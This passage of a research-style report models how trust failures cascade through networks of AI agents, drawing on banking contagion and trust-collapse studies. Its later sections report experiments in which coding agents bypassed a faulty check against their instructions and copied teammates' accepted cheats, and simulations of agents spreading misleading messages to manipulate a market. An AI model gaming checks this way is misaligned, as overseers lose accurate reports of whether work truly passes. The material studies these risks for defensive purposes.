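The next table also shows how often the fall of one randomly chosen agent would spread widely in a very large population, and how many agents would fall if it did.

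| Average ties z | z × P(X ≤ 2) | Chance that one fall spreads widely | Share of agents that then fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 42% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 1.36 | 67% | 89% |
| 3.8 | 1.02 | 10% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0% | – |

As the number of ties rises from 2.5 to 3.8, wide cascades become much rarer but also larger. An assessor who watched ten agents fall in the population with 3.8 ties would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no serious damage.

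The danger zone also depends on whether ties run both ways, as in joint work, or only one way, as endorsements may. If incoming and outgoing endorsements are independent, the condition becomes z × P(X ≤ 3) > 1, and the danger zone extends from about 1.0 to 5.8. With five ties per agent, the left side of the condition is 0.62 for two-way ties and 1.33 for one-way ties, so only the population with one-way ties is exposed to single falls.

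Gai and Kapadia simulated one-way networks with the same proportions as this example. Each of their 1,000 banks had 20% of its assets in loans to other banks and a capital buffer of 4%. The chance of widespread contagion peaked at about 80% when banks had three to four links on average. Above eight links, contagion broke out in at most five of every 1,000 simulations, but each time all the banks failed. Contagion therefore occurred well above the calculated limit of 5.8 links, which is exact only for an infinitely large network. In a small network, a minor cascade is more likely to hit the same bank twice, so an assessor should treat the edges of the window as approximate.

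### Why a robust network can also be fragile

Researchers describe networks like these as "robust yet fragile". Adding ties splits the damage from one agent's fall into smaller portions, which other agents' margins can absorb. But the added ties also give a large shock more routes to spread through the population.

In the example with six ties per agent, no single fall can spread widely, but a group of simultaneous falls can, because agents with five to nine partners start to lose two at once. We can estimate how large the group must be by treating the network as a branching tree, a method that *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes. If 80 of the 10,000 agents lose their standing together, the total that fall is about 270, but if 120 do, almost the whole population falls. The tipping point is about 1% of agents, so a test that failed only one agent at a time would miss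 the danger.

Such a collapse would also be hard to reverse. A fallen agent has only the 40 points it earned itself and needs another 16 from its partners to regain trust, which requires at least 80% of them to be in good standing. Restoring the agents that fell first would therefore help few others recover. This makes the population bistable, even though the rule for judging individual actions may have no tipping point.

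Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar reversal for debts. In their model, the outcome depends on whether the shock exceeds the banks' combined spare funds. A bank that fails passes on whatever losses it could not absorb. Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 4, and one of them leaves either 30 or 50 of its debts unpaid. The other nine can absorb 36 between them, which is enough to cover 30 but not 50.

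| Network | Other banks that fail after a loss of 30 | Other banks that fail after a loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other bank equally | 0 | 9 |
| Ring, in which each bank owes only the next | 7 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five | 4 | 4 |

The fully connected network does best after the smaller loss, since each bank loses only 3.3. After the larger loss, each bank loses 5.6 and all fail. Splitting the banks into two separate groups limits the damage in both cases, because outside creditors, rather than the other five banks, bear the losses that the failed group cannot absorb.

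A record of surviving shocks is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe. Gai and Kapadia (2010) suggest that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future resilience. An agent market may have survived the failure of several large members only because none of those failures hit a vulnerable point.

Adding ties may also make cooperation harder to sustain. Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping systemic risk*, noticed that their condition for bank contagion closely resembles a known rule about cooperation on networks. Under that rule, evolution favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping exceeds the average number of neighbours. If the benefit is three times the cost, agents would need fewer than three neighbours on average, which is inside the danger zone of the worked example. The rule was derived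 for populations without reputations, so a good rule for judging reputations may let agents have more ties and still cooperate.

### Hubs, clusters and bridges

Ties in real networks are spread less evenly than in these random ones. A few hubs may have hundreds of ties while most agents have two or three. Watts found that this inequality makes a network less vulnerable to the fall of a randomly chosen member, because the agents that one fallen partner can topple have few ties through which to pass on the damage. The fall of a hub is more dangerous. In the worked example with 3.8 ties on average, the fall of an agent with one tie starts a wide cascade about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent with ten ties.

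Smerlak and colleagues simulated 10,000 random networks with hubs and 10,000 without. Networks with hubs had fewer failures on average but a much higher chance of a catastrophe. Smerlak and colleagues calculate that connecting hubs mainly to members with few ties increases the damage, because more of a hub's partners are fragile. However, *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reviews simulations in which this arrangement made the system more stable. The results may differ because the calculation by Smerlak and colleagues includes only the hub's direct partners.

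A hub's failure endangers the partners that depend on it most. An agent with ten ties would survive losing any one of them if all counted equally, but not if the hub supplied 6 of its 20 points. The assessor should therefore compare each agent's margin with its largest single endorsement, not just count its ties. By ASPERN's count, the ERC-8004 registry is an extreme case, because most rated agents there depend on a single rater and a few addresses wrote many of the ratings. If a platform ignored ratings from distrusted raters, thousands of agents could lose their reputations when one busy address lost trust. The losses would spread further only if those agents had rated others.

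The hub's own margin also matters. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, simulated British banks and found that a network with a tightly connected core was especially prone to contagion when all banks were similar. When they used realistic balance sheets, in which the core banks had more capital relative to their loans to other banks, the danger fell considerably and the shape of the network mattered much less. The equivalent for agents would be to keep the scores of the most widely relied-on endorsers far above the cutoff.

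Clusters make cascades easier to start but can also contain them. Suppose that each of the 10,000 agents has exactly six partners and falls once two of them have fallen. If the agents form separate groups of seven, any two falls in the same group bring down the other five. In a random network, two fallen agents would rarely share a partner. This fits a result in Caccioli's review that cascades start more easily when an agent's partners are also partners of one another. But because the groups are separate, the collapse cannot spread beyond those seven agents.

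However, the gaps between groups stop large cascades. If 400 of these agents fall at once, almost all the agents fall in a random network, but only about 600 fall in total when the agents form separate groups. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson cite earlier work that recommends strong ties within clusters, so that members share small losses, and weak ties between clusters, to keep losses from spreading.

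Agents that bridge two clusters can undermine this protection. If the members of the second cluster have ten ties each, and one bridge falls, each of its partners there loses only 2 points. The damage then stops, because an agent in that cluster falls only after losing three partners. Several bridges are therefore dangerous only if at least three of them support the same agent, so the assessor should look for bridges that share a partner.

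### Running the test

The assessor first maps who supports whose score, and by how many points. The assessor should combine each operator's accounts, since twenty endorsements from one company amount to a single tie. The map should also include any other way in which a fall in one agent's score harms another agent.

That last point can change the result. Suppose a fallen agent in the six-tie example also leaves jobs unfinished, and each of its partners loses another point for late delivery. This loss alone would not topple an agent with a margin of 4, but combined with the lost record of joint work, it topples agents with up to six ties instead of four. The number that has to stay below 1 rises from 0.37 to 1.71, so a single fall can now spread.

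Caccioli describes evidence for this effect from a study of the Austrian banking system. The study found that unpaid loans and falling prices of assets that several banks owned each caused little contagion alone, but together they could destabilise the system if the banks' investments were similar enough.

Next, the assessor records every agent's margin rather than just the average, because Watts found that networks with more varied thresholds are more vulnerable. In the six-tie example, suppose half the agents have a margin of 2 and the other half a margin of 6. The average is still 4, but the critical number rises from 0.37 to 2.28. If buyers apply different cutoffs, the assessor should repeat the test for each common cutoff.

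If the exact ties are unknown, totals may be enough for a rough estimate of overall risk. *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks* (Ferracci and Cimini, 2021) compared a real European lending network with random ones in which each bank kept its total lending, total borrowing and number of partners. The overall risk was usually similar, but it differed significantly after the failure of Lehman Brothers and again in 2012, after the European Central Bank had introduced new long-term loans. An estimate from totals is thus least reliable during a crisis. The exact ties also mattered for judging individual banks.

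The assessor can then remove each agent's good standing in turn, recalculating all scores each time until no other agent loses its standing. With 10,000 agents, this takes 10,000 short simulations. The next step is to do the same with groups of different sizes, such as 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of agents. Some groups should be random and others chosen deliberately, such as the largest hubs or all the members of one cluster. Groups with a common exposure, such as a shared model, need separate treatment. The assessor should also repeat the single-agent tests with every margin lowered by a point or two, to represent a period when errors are more common. In the worked example, lowering the margin from 4 to 3 widens the danger zone from 1.1–3.9 ties to 1.0–7.5.

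There are far too many possible groups to test them all. If one group in 1,000 would cause a collapse, a sample of 1,000 random groups has a 37% chance of missing every such group. With a sample of 3,000, the chance falls to 5%.

The results should show the whole distribution of damage, for example how often more than 5% of agents fell, how many fell in the worst runs, and which agents started those runs. An average can hide rare but severe collapses. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations with more than eight links per bank, no more than about 0.5% of banks failed on average, but all of those failures came from the rare runs in which every bank failed.

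Simple measures of the network are a poor substitute for stress-testing it. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson found that most such measures did not reliably predict contagion among realistic banks, although a bank's number of links did help predict how much damage its own failure would cause. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that popular measures of a bank's importance can pick out the wrong banks. They propose a "harmonic distance" that measures how exposed one bank is to trouble at another. In their model, when a shock is large, every bank within a certain harmonic distance of the troubled one fails.

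Even a full simulation can underestimate the risk of contagion. *Default Cascades* (2012) notes that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis generally found that one bank's failure would not cause others to fail, and that the crisis raised doubts about their methods. Caccioli offers two explanations. The tests usually covered only one route of contagion, and they assumed that a bank did no harm to its lenders until it failed.

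### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Contracts and accounts determine how much lenders lose when a borrower defaults, but the loss to a disgraced agent's partners depends on a scoring rule that the platform can change. If the platform in the worked example let half of a fallen partner's points keep counting, one fall would take only 10/k points from an agent with k ties. That would topple only agents with one or two ties, which are too few to carry a wide cascade at any value of z. Raising every margin from 4 to 5, for example by lowering the cutoff to 55, would also prevent wide cascades. Either change would be quicker than anything a bank regulator can do, but it would also help dishonest agents, who could keep more of the credit they had gained from one another.

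A badly chosen scoring rule could make agents more fragile than banks. In the worked example, a partner's record counts in full until the partner falls below the cutoff. Some systems may instead give the record gradually less weight as the partner's score declines. Caccioli describes a bank model, DebtRank, that works this way. If a borrower loses a tenth of its capital buffer, its lenders write off a tenth of what it owes them. Small losses grow if the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of loans relative to buffers exceeds 1.

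For the agents in the example, that number would be 20/4 = 5, however many ties they had. If an agent with six partners lost 1 point, those partners would lose 5 points in total, and the losses would keep growing. If endorsements instead shrank in proportion to the partner's whole score of 60, a rule that would look almost the same to a user, the number would be 20/60, or one third, and the losses would die out.

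Unlike a failed bank, a fallen agent may be able to return the next morning under a new name. This reduces the loss to the agent and its operator, but its former partners still lose the support of the old name. The new name also starts with few ties or none. If many agents replaced their identities after a shock, a population with six ties per agent could drop into the danger zone below four. Operators can also invent partners, so that an agent with one real supporter appears to have twenty.

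The bank models also give banks few choices. Gai and Kapadia assume that contagion moves too fast for banks to change their links, and their banks cannot decide whether to fail. But AI agents may be able to check a partner's score and cut ties within seconds. A stress test with fixed ties therefore shows what would happen if no agent reacted, and reactions could make the outcome better or much worse.

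## Modelling runs in which agents cut their ties

Real agents can cut ties with a troubled partner before the trouble reaches them, and if only a few do so, the damage may stop there. But an agent that loses a partner also loses that partner's support, and others can see the departure. This makes the agent look worse to its remaining partners, which may leave too. A stress test with fixed ties cannot show this kind of run.

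Agents may even leave a partner they still trust. *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet, 2014) gives the example of a firm whose business partner gets caught up in a scandal. Unless the firm quickly cuts that tie, its other partners may suspect that it is involved and leave. The paper studies such reactions with a model in which trust and ties change together. The model was meant to represent people, companies and banks, not AI agents.

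### The three parts of an agent's trustworthiness

In this model, each agent has a trustworthiness score h, which can be any positive or negative number:

h = q + f h* k tanh(a/h*) + d × min(0, Δh).

Here q is the agent's own quality, such as the health of a business. It lies between 0 and 2 in the simulations.

The middle term is the support the agent gets from its k partners, whose average score is a. The tanh function levels off at 1 for high values and at −1 for very negative ones. With the usual settings of f = 1 and h* = 5, each partner adds about 5 points if a is high and subtracts about 5 if a is very low.

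The last term is a penalty for a recent fall in the score. Δh is the latest change, and only falls count. The number d, which da Gama Batista and colleagues call the "panic factor", sets how strongly others react to a fall.

Suppose an agent has a quality of 1 and ten highly trusted partners, so its score is 51. If one partner leaves, the agent loses 5 points of support. The penalty then lowers the score further, which counts as another fall at the next step. The table shows how the score changes if the other nine partners stay and remain highly trusted.

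| Step | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 1 | 46 | 41 | 36 | 31 | 21 |
| 2 | 46 | 36 | 16 | −14 | −104 |
| 3 | 46 | 41 | 6 | −89 | −579 |
| 4 | 46 | 46 | 26 | −179 | −2,329 |
| 5 | 46 | 46 | 46 | −224 | −8,704 |

With d = 3, the score returns to 46 at step 7 because the penalty disappears once the score stops falling. With d above 4, the score never stops falling. Da Gama Batista and colleagues derive the same limit for an agent that has lost all its partners.

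### How ties form and break

The model repeatedly picks two agents at random and reviews the relationship between them. If they have no tie, they form one with probability (r/N) × z/(1 + z), where N is the number of agents and r is their general willingness to start new relationships. If they already have a tie, it breaks with probability 1/(1 + z). In both cases,

z = exp(α × average score of all agents − β × difference between the two agents' scores).

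Ties therefore form more easily and last longer when the whole population is trusting. They are harder to form and keep when the two agents' scores are far apart, because the model assumes agents prefer partners of similar standing. The next table shows the result for 100 agents with r = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.

| Average score | Chance that a reviewed pair forms a tie | Chance that a reviewed tie breaks | Share of possible ties in the long run |
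|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | below 0.01% | 99% | below 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.7% | 60% |
| 10 | 1% | below 0.01% | over 99% |

Trust and ties reinforce each other. With these settings and no panic, the network would always fill up with ties. A high panic factor or a strong preference for similar partners (a high β) creates a second stable state, in which the network is sparse and trust is low. Agents in this state keep trying to connect, but small setbacks destroy their trust before it can grow.

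Over a wide range of settings, the population's final state depends on how many ties it starts with. In simulations of 200 agents without panic, a network that began with no ties became dense only if β was below about 1.5, while one that began with 90% of all possible ties became completely sparse only if β was above about 10.

### One run from build-up to collapse

One of the published runs has 100 agents, a panic factor of 3.9 and no preference for similar partners. It begins with no ties, so each agent's score is just its own quality, which averages 1. At that average, 27% of reviewed ties break. Occasionally, enough ties survive to raise the average score, and once it reaches 5, ties hardly ever break. But even then, only 1% of reviewed pairs without a tie form one, so the network fills up slowly.

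Eventually nearly every pair of agents has a tie. Nothing outside the population changes during the run, but by chance a few ties then break close together. Each break reduces both agents' support, and the panic factor turns these small losses into large ones. The agents' other partners lose support in turn. Once the average score is well below zero, almost every reviewed tie breaks, so the network collapses far faster than it grew. The average score then swings wildly, mostly below zero, until enough ties survive for trust to grow again.

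Populations of up to about 100 agents can jump between the two states by chance. These jumps quickly become rarer as the population grows, so a larger population's state depends on its history. A market of 10,000 agents is therefore unlikely to collapse by chance alone, but a cluster of 50 agents that deal mainly with one another could.

A gradual change in conditions can still make a large population's network collapse. When da Gama Batista and colleagues slowly lowered every agent's own quality, the dense network survived until the loss roughly cancelled out all the support agents got from their partners. It then disintegrated, and it did not re-form until the researchers had restored almost all of the lost quality.

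If agents do prefer similar partners, an agent whose score falls can lose its ties even when the rest of the population is healthy. Suppose d and β are both 2 and all other agents have scores of 51. An agent at 36 is safe, but at 16 it is almost certain to lose any tie that comes up for review. As the first table shows, losing one partner lowers an agent's score from 51 to 16 in two steps. Each further cut then takes 5 points from each of the two agents, so the scores of the partners that leave start to fall as well.

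The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If the same 5 points of support were lost evenly over five steps, the score would never drop below 27, and a reviewed tie would have at most a 5% chance of breaking. Stored scores can therefore be dangerous, because they turn a gradual decline into one sudden drop.

### Other ways in which networks of trust fall apart

A network can collapse even if nobody distrusts anyone. In *The Rise and Fall of a Networked Society*, Marsili, Vega-Redondo and Slanina studied an earlier model in which ties disappear at random. Agents occasionally meet a new partner by chance but find most of them through their existing partners' contacts.

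In simulations of 1,000 and 2,000 agents, the network jumped from sparse to dense when these referrals became frequent enough. When referrals became rarer again, the network stayed dense even at frequencies well below the one at which it had formed. Referrals in a dense network usually lead to someone new, but in a sparse one they mostly lead back to agents that already know each other.

The trap disappeared once agents met strangers by chance at more than about 5% of the rate at which each tie ended. A market with an open directory may therefore recover more easily than one where agents find partners only through recommendations.

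Anand, Gai and Marsili (2009), in *Financial crises and the evaporation of trust*, added a reason to leave. Their agents lend to one another, and from time to time news about a borrower's finances reaches all its lenders. A lender that pulls out gets nothing further. A lender that stays gains 1 − c if enough others stay too, and loses c if they don't. If the borrower has ℓ lenders, has made b loans of its own and holds b₀ in cash, its lenders all pull out when

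c(ℓ + 1) > b + b₀ + 1.

Suppose a borrower has ten lenders, six outstanding loans and one unit of cash, and that c is 0.7. The left side is 7.7 and the right side is 8, so the lenders stay. If one of the borrower's own debtors then fails, the right side drops to 7, and all ten lenders leave at the next news. The borrower goes bankrupt, which weakens the agents that had lent to it. Outside shocks do not cause any of the failures in this model.

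When loans are long, dense and sparse networks are both stable over a middle range of c. After a collapse, c must fall well below its earlier tipping point before lending recovers. This sharp transition occurs only if news arrives often during the life of a loan. So publishing agents' scores more frequently could make runs more likely, even if every score is accurate. But the result depends on the assumption that all lenders see the news at the same time and follow the same rule.

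Cooperation can also collapse because agents form too many ties. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) simulates a network in which each newcomer copies a successful parent and connects to the parent, some of the parent's contacts and a few strangers. An operator does something similar when it copies a successful agent along with its contact list. In the simulations, each cooperator divides a fixed amount of help among its contacts, while defectors give nothing.

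When newcomers connect to few strangers, cooperators mostly deal with other cooperators and do well. But once nearly everyone cooperates, almost any new contact is worth having, so individuals that connect to more strangers do better and spread. Cooperators and defectors then mix, and cooperation collapses.

Deducting points from agents for each tie they have can prevent this collapse. When each cooperator had 2 points of help to share among its contacts, deducting 0.4 points per tie led to more cooperation than deducting nothing, but left the population worse off on average. When cooperators instead gave the full benefit to every contact and lost points separately for each one, deducting points for ties did not save cooperation. This second case seems closer to software agents, because helping one partner need not leave less for the next. However, Akçay's agents have no reputations, so they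 cannot refuse to help known cheats.

### Runs with AI decision-makers

Two groups of researchers have put AI systems in the position of people deciding whether to withdraw money. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, used a game about an investment fund. Each investor can redeem its share for a certain payment or stay in the hope of earning more. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which reduces the earnings of those who stay. If N investors hold shares and W others redeem, an investor who stays earns

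[N − W(1 + λ)]/(N − W) × R × θ

for every 1 it would have received by redeeming. Here λ is the extra cost of selling assets, R is the fund's return and θ measures how strong its investments are.

Suppose there are ten investors, λ is 5% and R is 2. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2θ, so it is the better choice when θ is above 0.5. If all nine others redeem, staying pays 1.1θ and is better only when θ is above 0.91. Between these two values of θ, the best choice depends on what the others do.

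The researchers compared language models with Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error what reward each action tends to bring. Both kinds redeemed when the fund was very weak and stayed when it was very strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents settled on a single cutoff, but the language models split. Copies of the same model with the same prompt reached different conclusions about what the other agents would do.

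Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) report in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that the Q-learning agents behaved very differently when the fund could default. All of them redeemed even when the fund was strong, while the language models never did. In this version, an investor who stayed got the full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing, so the average payoff was unchanged.

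The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. If staying yields 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, it averages 1.8, while redeeming always yields 1. But an agent that gets nothing in its first few attempts may conclude that staying is worth less than 1. It then redeems every time and never discovers its mistake, because the agents also experiment less as training goes on.

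An agent that learns which partners to trust could make the same mistake, dropping a good partner after one or two bad experiences and never gathering the evidence that would correct the error. Agents that rely on language models seem less prone to this, at least when the prompt gives them the odds. In a real market, they would have to estimate the odds from experience, which the experiment did not require.

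The full paper by Anand and colleagues, a European Central Bank working paper, adds a test in which each investor received a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength. The language models then formed similar expectations of one another and redeemed when their estimates fell below roughly the level that theory predicts. So agents that read the same middling score in a registry may react differently, whereas agents that also have their own evidence may all leave at about the same point. That would make a run easier to predict but not necessarily less likely.

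In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated three banks with 50 depositors each. They modelled two on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which both failed in 2023, and the third on a safer regional bank. In the full version of the simulation, GPT-4.1 mini decided for each depositor whether to withdraw and what to post on social media.

In this simulation, losing depositors makes a bank look worse. If a share w of depositors withdraws in a round, the bank's published probability of default changes by

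0.15w − 0.01(1 − w).

Random shocks aside, the bank therefore looks riskier in the next round if more than about 6% of its depositors withdraw, and safer if fewer do.

The researchers ran 4,900 simulations, 20 for each of 245 combinations of settings. They varied how strongly news of Silicon Valley Bank's distress affected First Republic (the "spillover rate"), how many depositors the banks shared and how closely depositors were connected. The table shows how often First Republic failed when different channels were active.

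| Active channels | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Spillover of news only | 5% |
| Connections between depositors only | 5% |
| Shared depositors only | 20% |
| Shared depositors and connections | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Channels that did little harm on their own were dangerous together, much as unpaid loans and falling asset prices were in the Austrian study. But each row covers only 20 runs, and the last two rows differ by just four failures.

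Rajan and Ruaño report that contagion rose sharply at a spillover rate of about 0.10, above which First Republic failed in most runs. Their detailed results support a steep rise below 0.30 much better than a tipping point at 0.10. The bank failed in 35% to 55% of runs at a rate of 0.15, depending on the other settings, and in 80% to 100% at 0.30 across most settings. As the table shows, it could also fail in most runs with no spillover.

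The simulation also reveals little about how language models react without instructions on how to behave. The prompt told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if their neighbours were worried or if many people had withdrawn in the previous round, so parts of the banks' decline were built into the instructions. Simple agents using a fixed formula produced a tipping point in the same place, which suggests that it came from the simulation's design rather than the model's judgement.

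### From withdrawing money to withholding help

Savers run on a bank because its cash is limited, so those who withdraw first get paid and those who wait may not. Refusing to help an agent does not use up anything that other agents need. A refusal is also easier to reverse, because the agent that refused can help at the next encounter. An agent that holds other agents' deposits or prepayments could face an ordinary bank run, but in most reputation-based cooperation a rush would need some other cause.

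The judging rule can supply one. Suppose that helping costs 1 point and gives the recipient 3, that each agent forms its own verdicts without errors, and that a share p of observers distrusts a particular agent. Under stern judging, a donor that helps this agent earns a good mark from everyone else, which is worth 3(1 − p) in future help. A donor that refuses earns a good mark from the observers who distrust the agent, which is worth 3p. Helping is the better choice only if

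3(1 − p) − 1 > 3p,

or if p is below one third. The same calculation for two other rules gives different limits.

| Judging rule | Share of distrustful observers above which helping no longer pays |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 33% |
| Simple standing | 67% |
| Image scoring | none: helping always pays |

Above the limit, even donors that trust the agent do better by refusing. Stern judging therefore comes closest to meeting the conditions for a bank run. Image scoring avoids those conditions but gives agents no reason to refuse cheats.

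For a run to sustain itself, refusals must also create more distrust. They do not in the standard models of indirect reciprocity, where an agent's reputation depends only on how it treats others. In a real market, refusals could create distrust in at least three ways: agents might copy one another's verdicts, the scoring rule might deduct points for lost endorsements, or a dropped agent might no longer be able to finish its jobs. If an assessor finds none of these, a run on reputation is much less likely.

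The models of trust networks also leave out the benefits of cutting ties. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, cooperative agents protected themselves by cutting ties with defectors. An assessor who simulates a run should therefore let agents cut ties with proven defectors, and look for ties that are cut after other cuts without any new misconduct.

Such a simulation needs a realistic panic factor. One way to estimate it is to show the deployed agents two partners with equal scores, one steady and one that has just fallen, and compare how often the agents drop each partner. Neither the fund game nor the bank simulation included this comparison, so they provide no value of d for AI agents.

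## Telling contagion apart from shared failure in AI agents

If 2,000 of the 10,000 agents in a market stop helping others on the same afternoon, they may be copying one another, as in a bank run, or the same problem may have affected them all, such as a faulty update to a model they share.

Contagion and shared failure need different remedies. If refusals are spreading from agent to agent, the platform can limit what agents see of one another or separate the affected cluster from the rest. Neither measure helps against a faulty update, because every agent that received it would refuse even in isolation. The platform has to withdraw the update or move the agents to another model. Separating agents could also do harm in that case, because healthy agents would lose good partners.

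### Why ordinary records cannot settle the question

Under contagion, agents whose partners have defected should defect more often. Shared failure can produce the same pattern, because similar agents often deal with each other. Suppose half the agents run on model A and half on model B, and nine in ten of each agent's partners run on its own model. A faulty update makes 40% of model A agents defect, compared with 2% of model B agents. The partners of an agent that defects are about twice as likely to defect as the partners of an agent that cooperates (35% against 17%), even though no agent has influenced any other.

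Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers who only observe a network generally cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with ties also tend to share surroundings that affect them all. Connected AI agents might, for example, all rely on a payment service that has broken down.

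Timing helps a little in telling contagion from shared failure. A faulty update can hit unconnected agents at the same moment, whereas a single defector in the earlier example of anonymous encounters needed 13 rounds to turn half of 10,000 agents. But software can run 13 rounds in seconds, and a public registry shows a bad verdict to everyone at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) conclude in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that population-wide totals cannot separate a shared cause from agents' reactions to one another. The assessor has to change which agents can reach each other and observe the effect.

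### Planting a defector

The basic experiment uses copies of the agents in a simulated market. The assessor plants one defector and shows its behavior to a random selection of agents but not to the rest. Other copies work in isolation, without information about what other agents do, and some of these receive the suspected cause, such as the update.

| Condition | If agents copy one another | If agents share a fault |
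|---|---|---|
| Isolated, without the update | Few defect | Few defect |
| Isolated, with the update | Few defect | Many defect |
| In a group without the update, defector hidden | Few defect | Few defect |
| In a group without the update, defector visible | Many defect | Few defect |

If many agents defect in both the second and the fourth condition, contagion and shared failure are both at work. The agents that see the defector are chosen at random, so similarity between them cannot explain the result.

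### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used this approach to study cheating. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents on six leading models, though about 80% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty automatic check that no honest solution could pass. They could report the fault or get past the check in a way their instructions forbade.

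Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

This gap probably overstates the contagion. The cheats seem to have arisen within the teams, so a problem that tempted every agent would have led agents both to see more cheats and to cheat more, even without copying. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated although the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a shared cause, a sentence in the instructions saying that work passing the check would count as accepted. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

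Planted cheats give a cleaner measure. In a later experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one cheat was enough to produce most of the effect. But nearly half of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated after seeing one would probably have cheated anyway.

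Seeing one cheat made GPT-4.1 agents 77 percentage points more likely to cheat, so if six of them see each cheat, it would lead to roughly 4.6 more at first. In a mixed population where the other agents never copy cheating, the spread would die out only if fewer than about 22% of agents behaved like GPT-4.1.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved like an agent that never copies, reporting the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But an agent that copied 3.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of showing no copying in 84 cases, and Vaid tested no other Claude model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating can pass between agents, but in their experiments the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied often and GPT-5.5 rarely did.

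Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Punishing a defector in public may therefore deter others less than a platform expects. (Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating and are covered with prevention.)

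An accepted cheat can influence others by showing them that the group tolerates cheating and how to do it. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which fits the second. Refusing to help another agent takes no know-how, so if agents copied mainly to learn a method, refusals might spread less easily than these cheats did.

The influence also lasted within a conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem, where nobody had posted any work yet, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

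### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first of two problems rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

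That first 11% can't be mainly contagion. It amounts to about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network, but only six could see the planted cheater, so at least 15 must have had another reason to cheat. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing others fail was one reason. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the check, while none cheated when the record was empty. Some of the apparent contagion was probably a reaction to a difficulty that all the agents faced. On the second problem, no ordinary agent cheated, despite the planted cheater.

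Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random ties and 26% in clustered ones. This is consistent with the idea that clusters help contain a cascade, but Vaid warns that the comparison had little statistical power. Agents in the same network influence each other, so the effective sample is at most a dozen networks rather than thousands of independent agents.

### How many harmful agents a larger population can withstand

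A test with 256 agents does not directly show what would happen with 10,000. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how size affects a simulated financial market, using 100 to 2,000 agents. The agents exchanged messages and traded for 30 simulated days, while some sent misleading messages to manipulate an asset's price. A run counted as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and the market also suffered a severe price distortion or a severe shortage of willing traders.

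At every population size, collapse was rare when few agents were harmful and became common over a narrow range as their share rose. With 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of them, or about 5 agents, were harmful. With 2,000 agents, it reached 50% at only 2.2%, though that is 44 agents. The table compares this result with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Harmful share needed among 2,000 agents | Harmful agents needed |
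|---|---|---|
| The number needed stays the same as among 100 agents | 0.2% | 5 |
| What the simulations found | 2.2% | 44 |
| The share needed stays the same as among 100 agents | 4.7% | 94 |

If N is the size of the population, the results roughly follow the scaling law

critical share ∝ N^(−0.222), critical number ∝ N^(0.778).

The two exponents differ by exactly 1 because the critical number is the critical share multiplied by N. Each doubling of the population lowers the critical share by about 14% and raises the critical number by about 71%. If the scaling law held beyond the sizes tested, a market of 10,000 agents would have a 50% chance of collapse with about 150 harmful agents, or 1.5% of the population.

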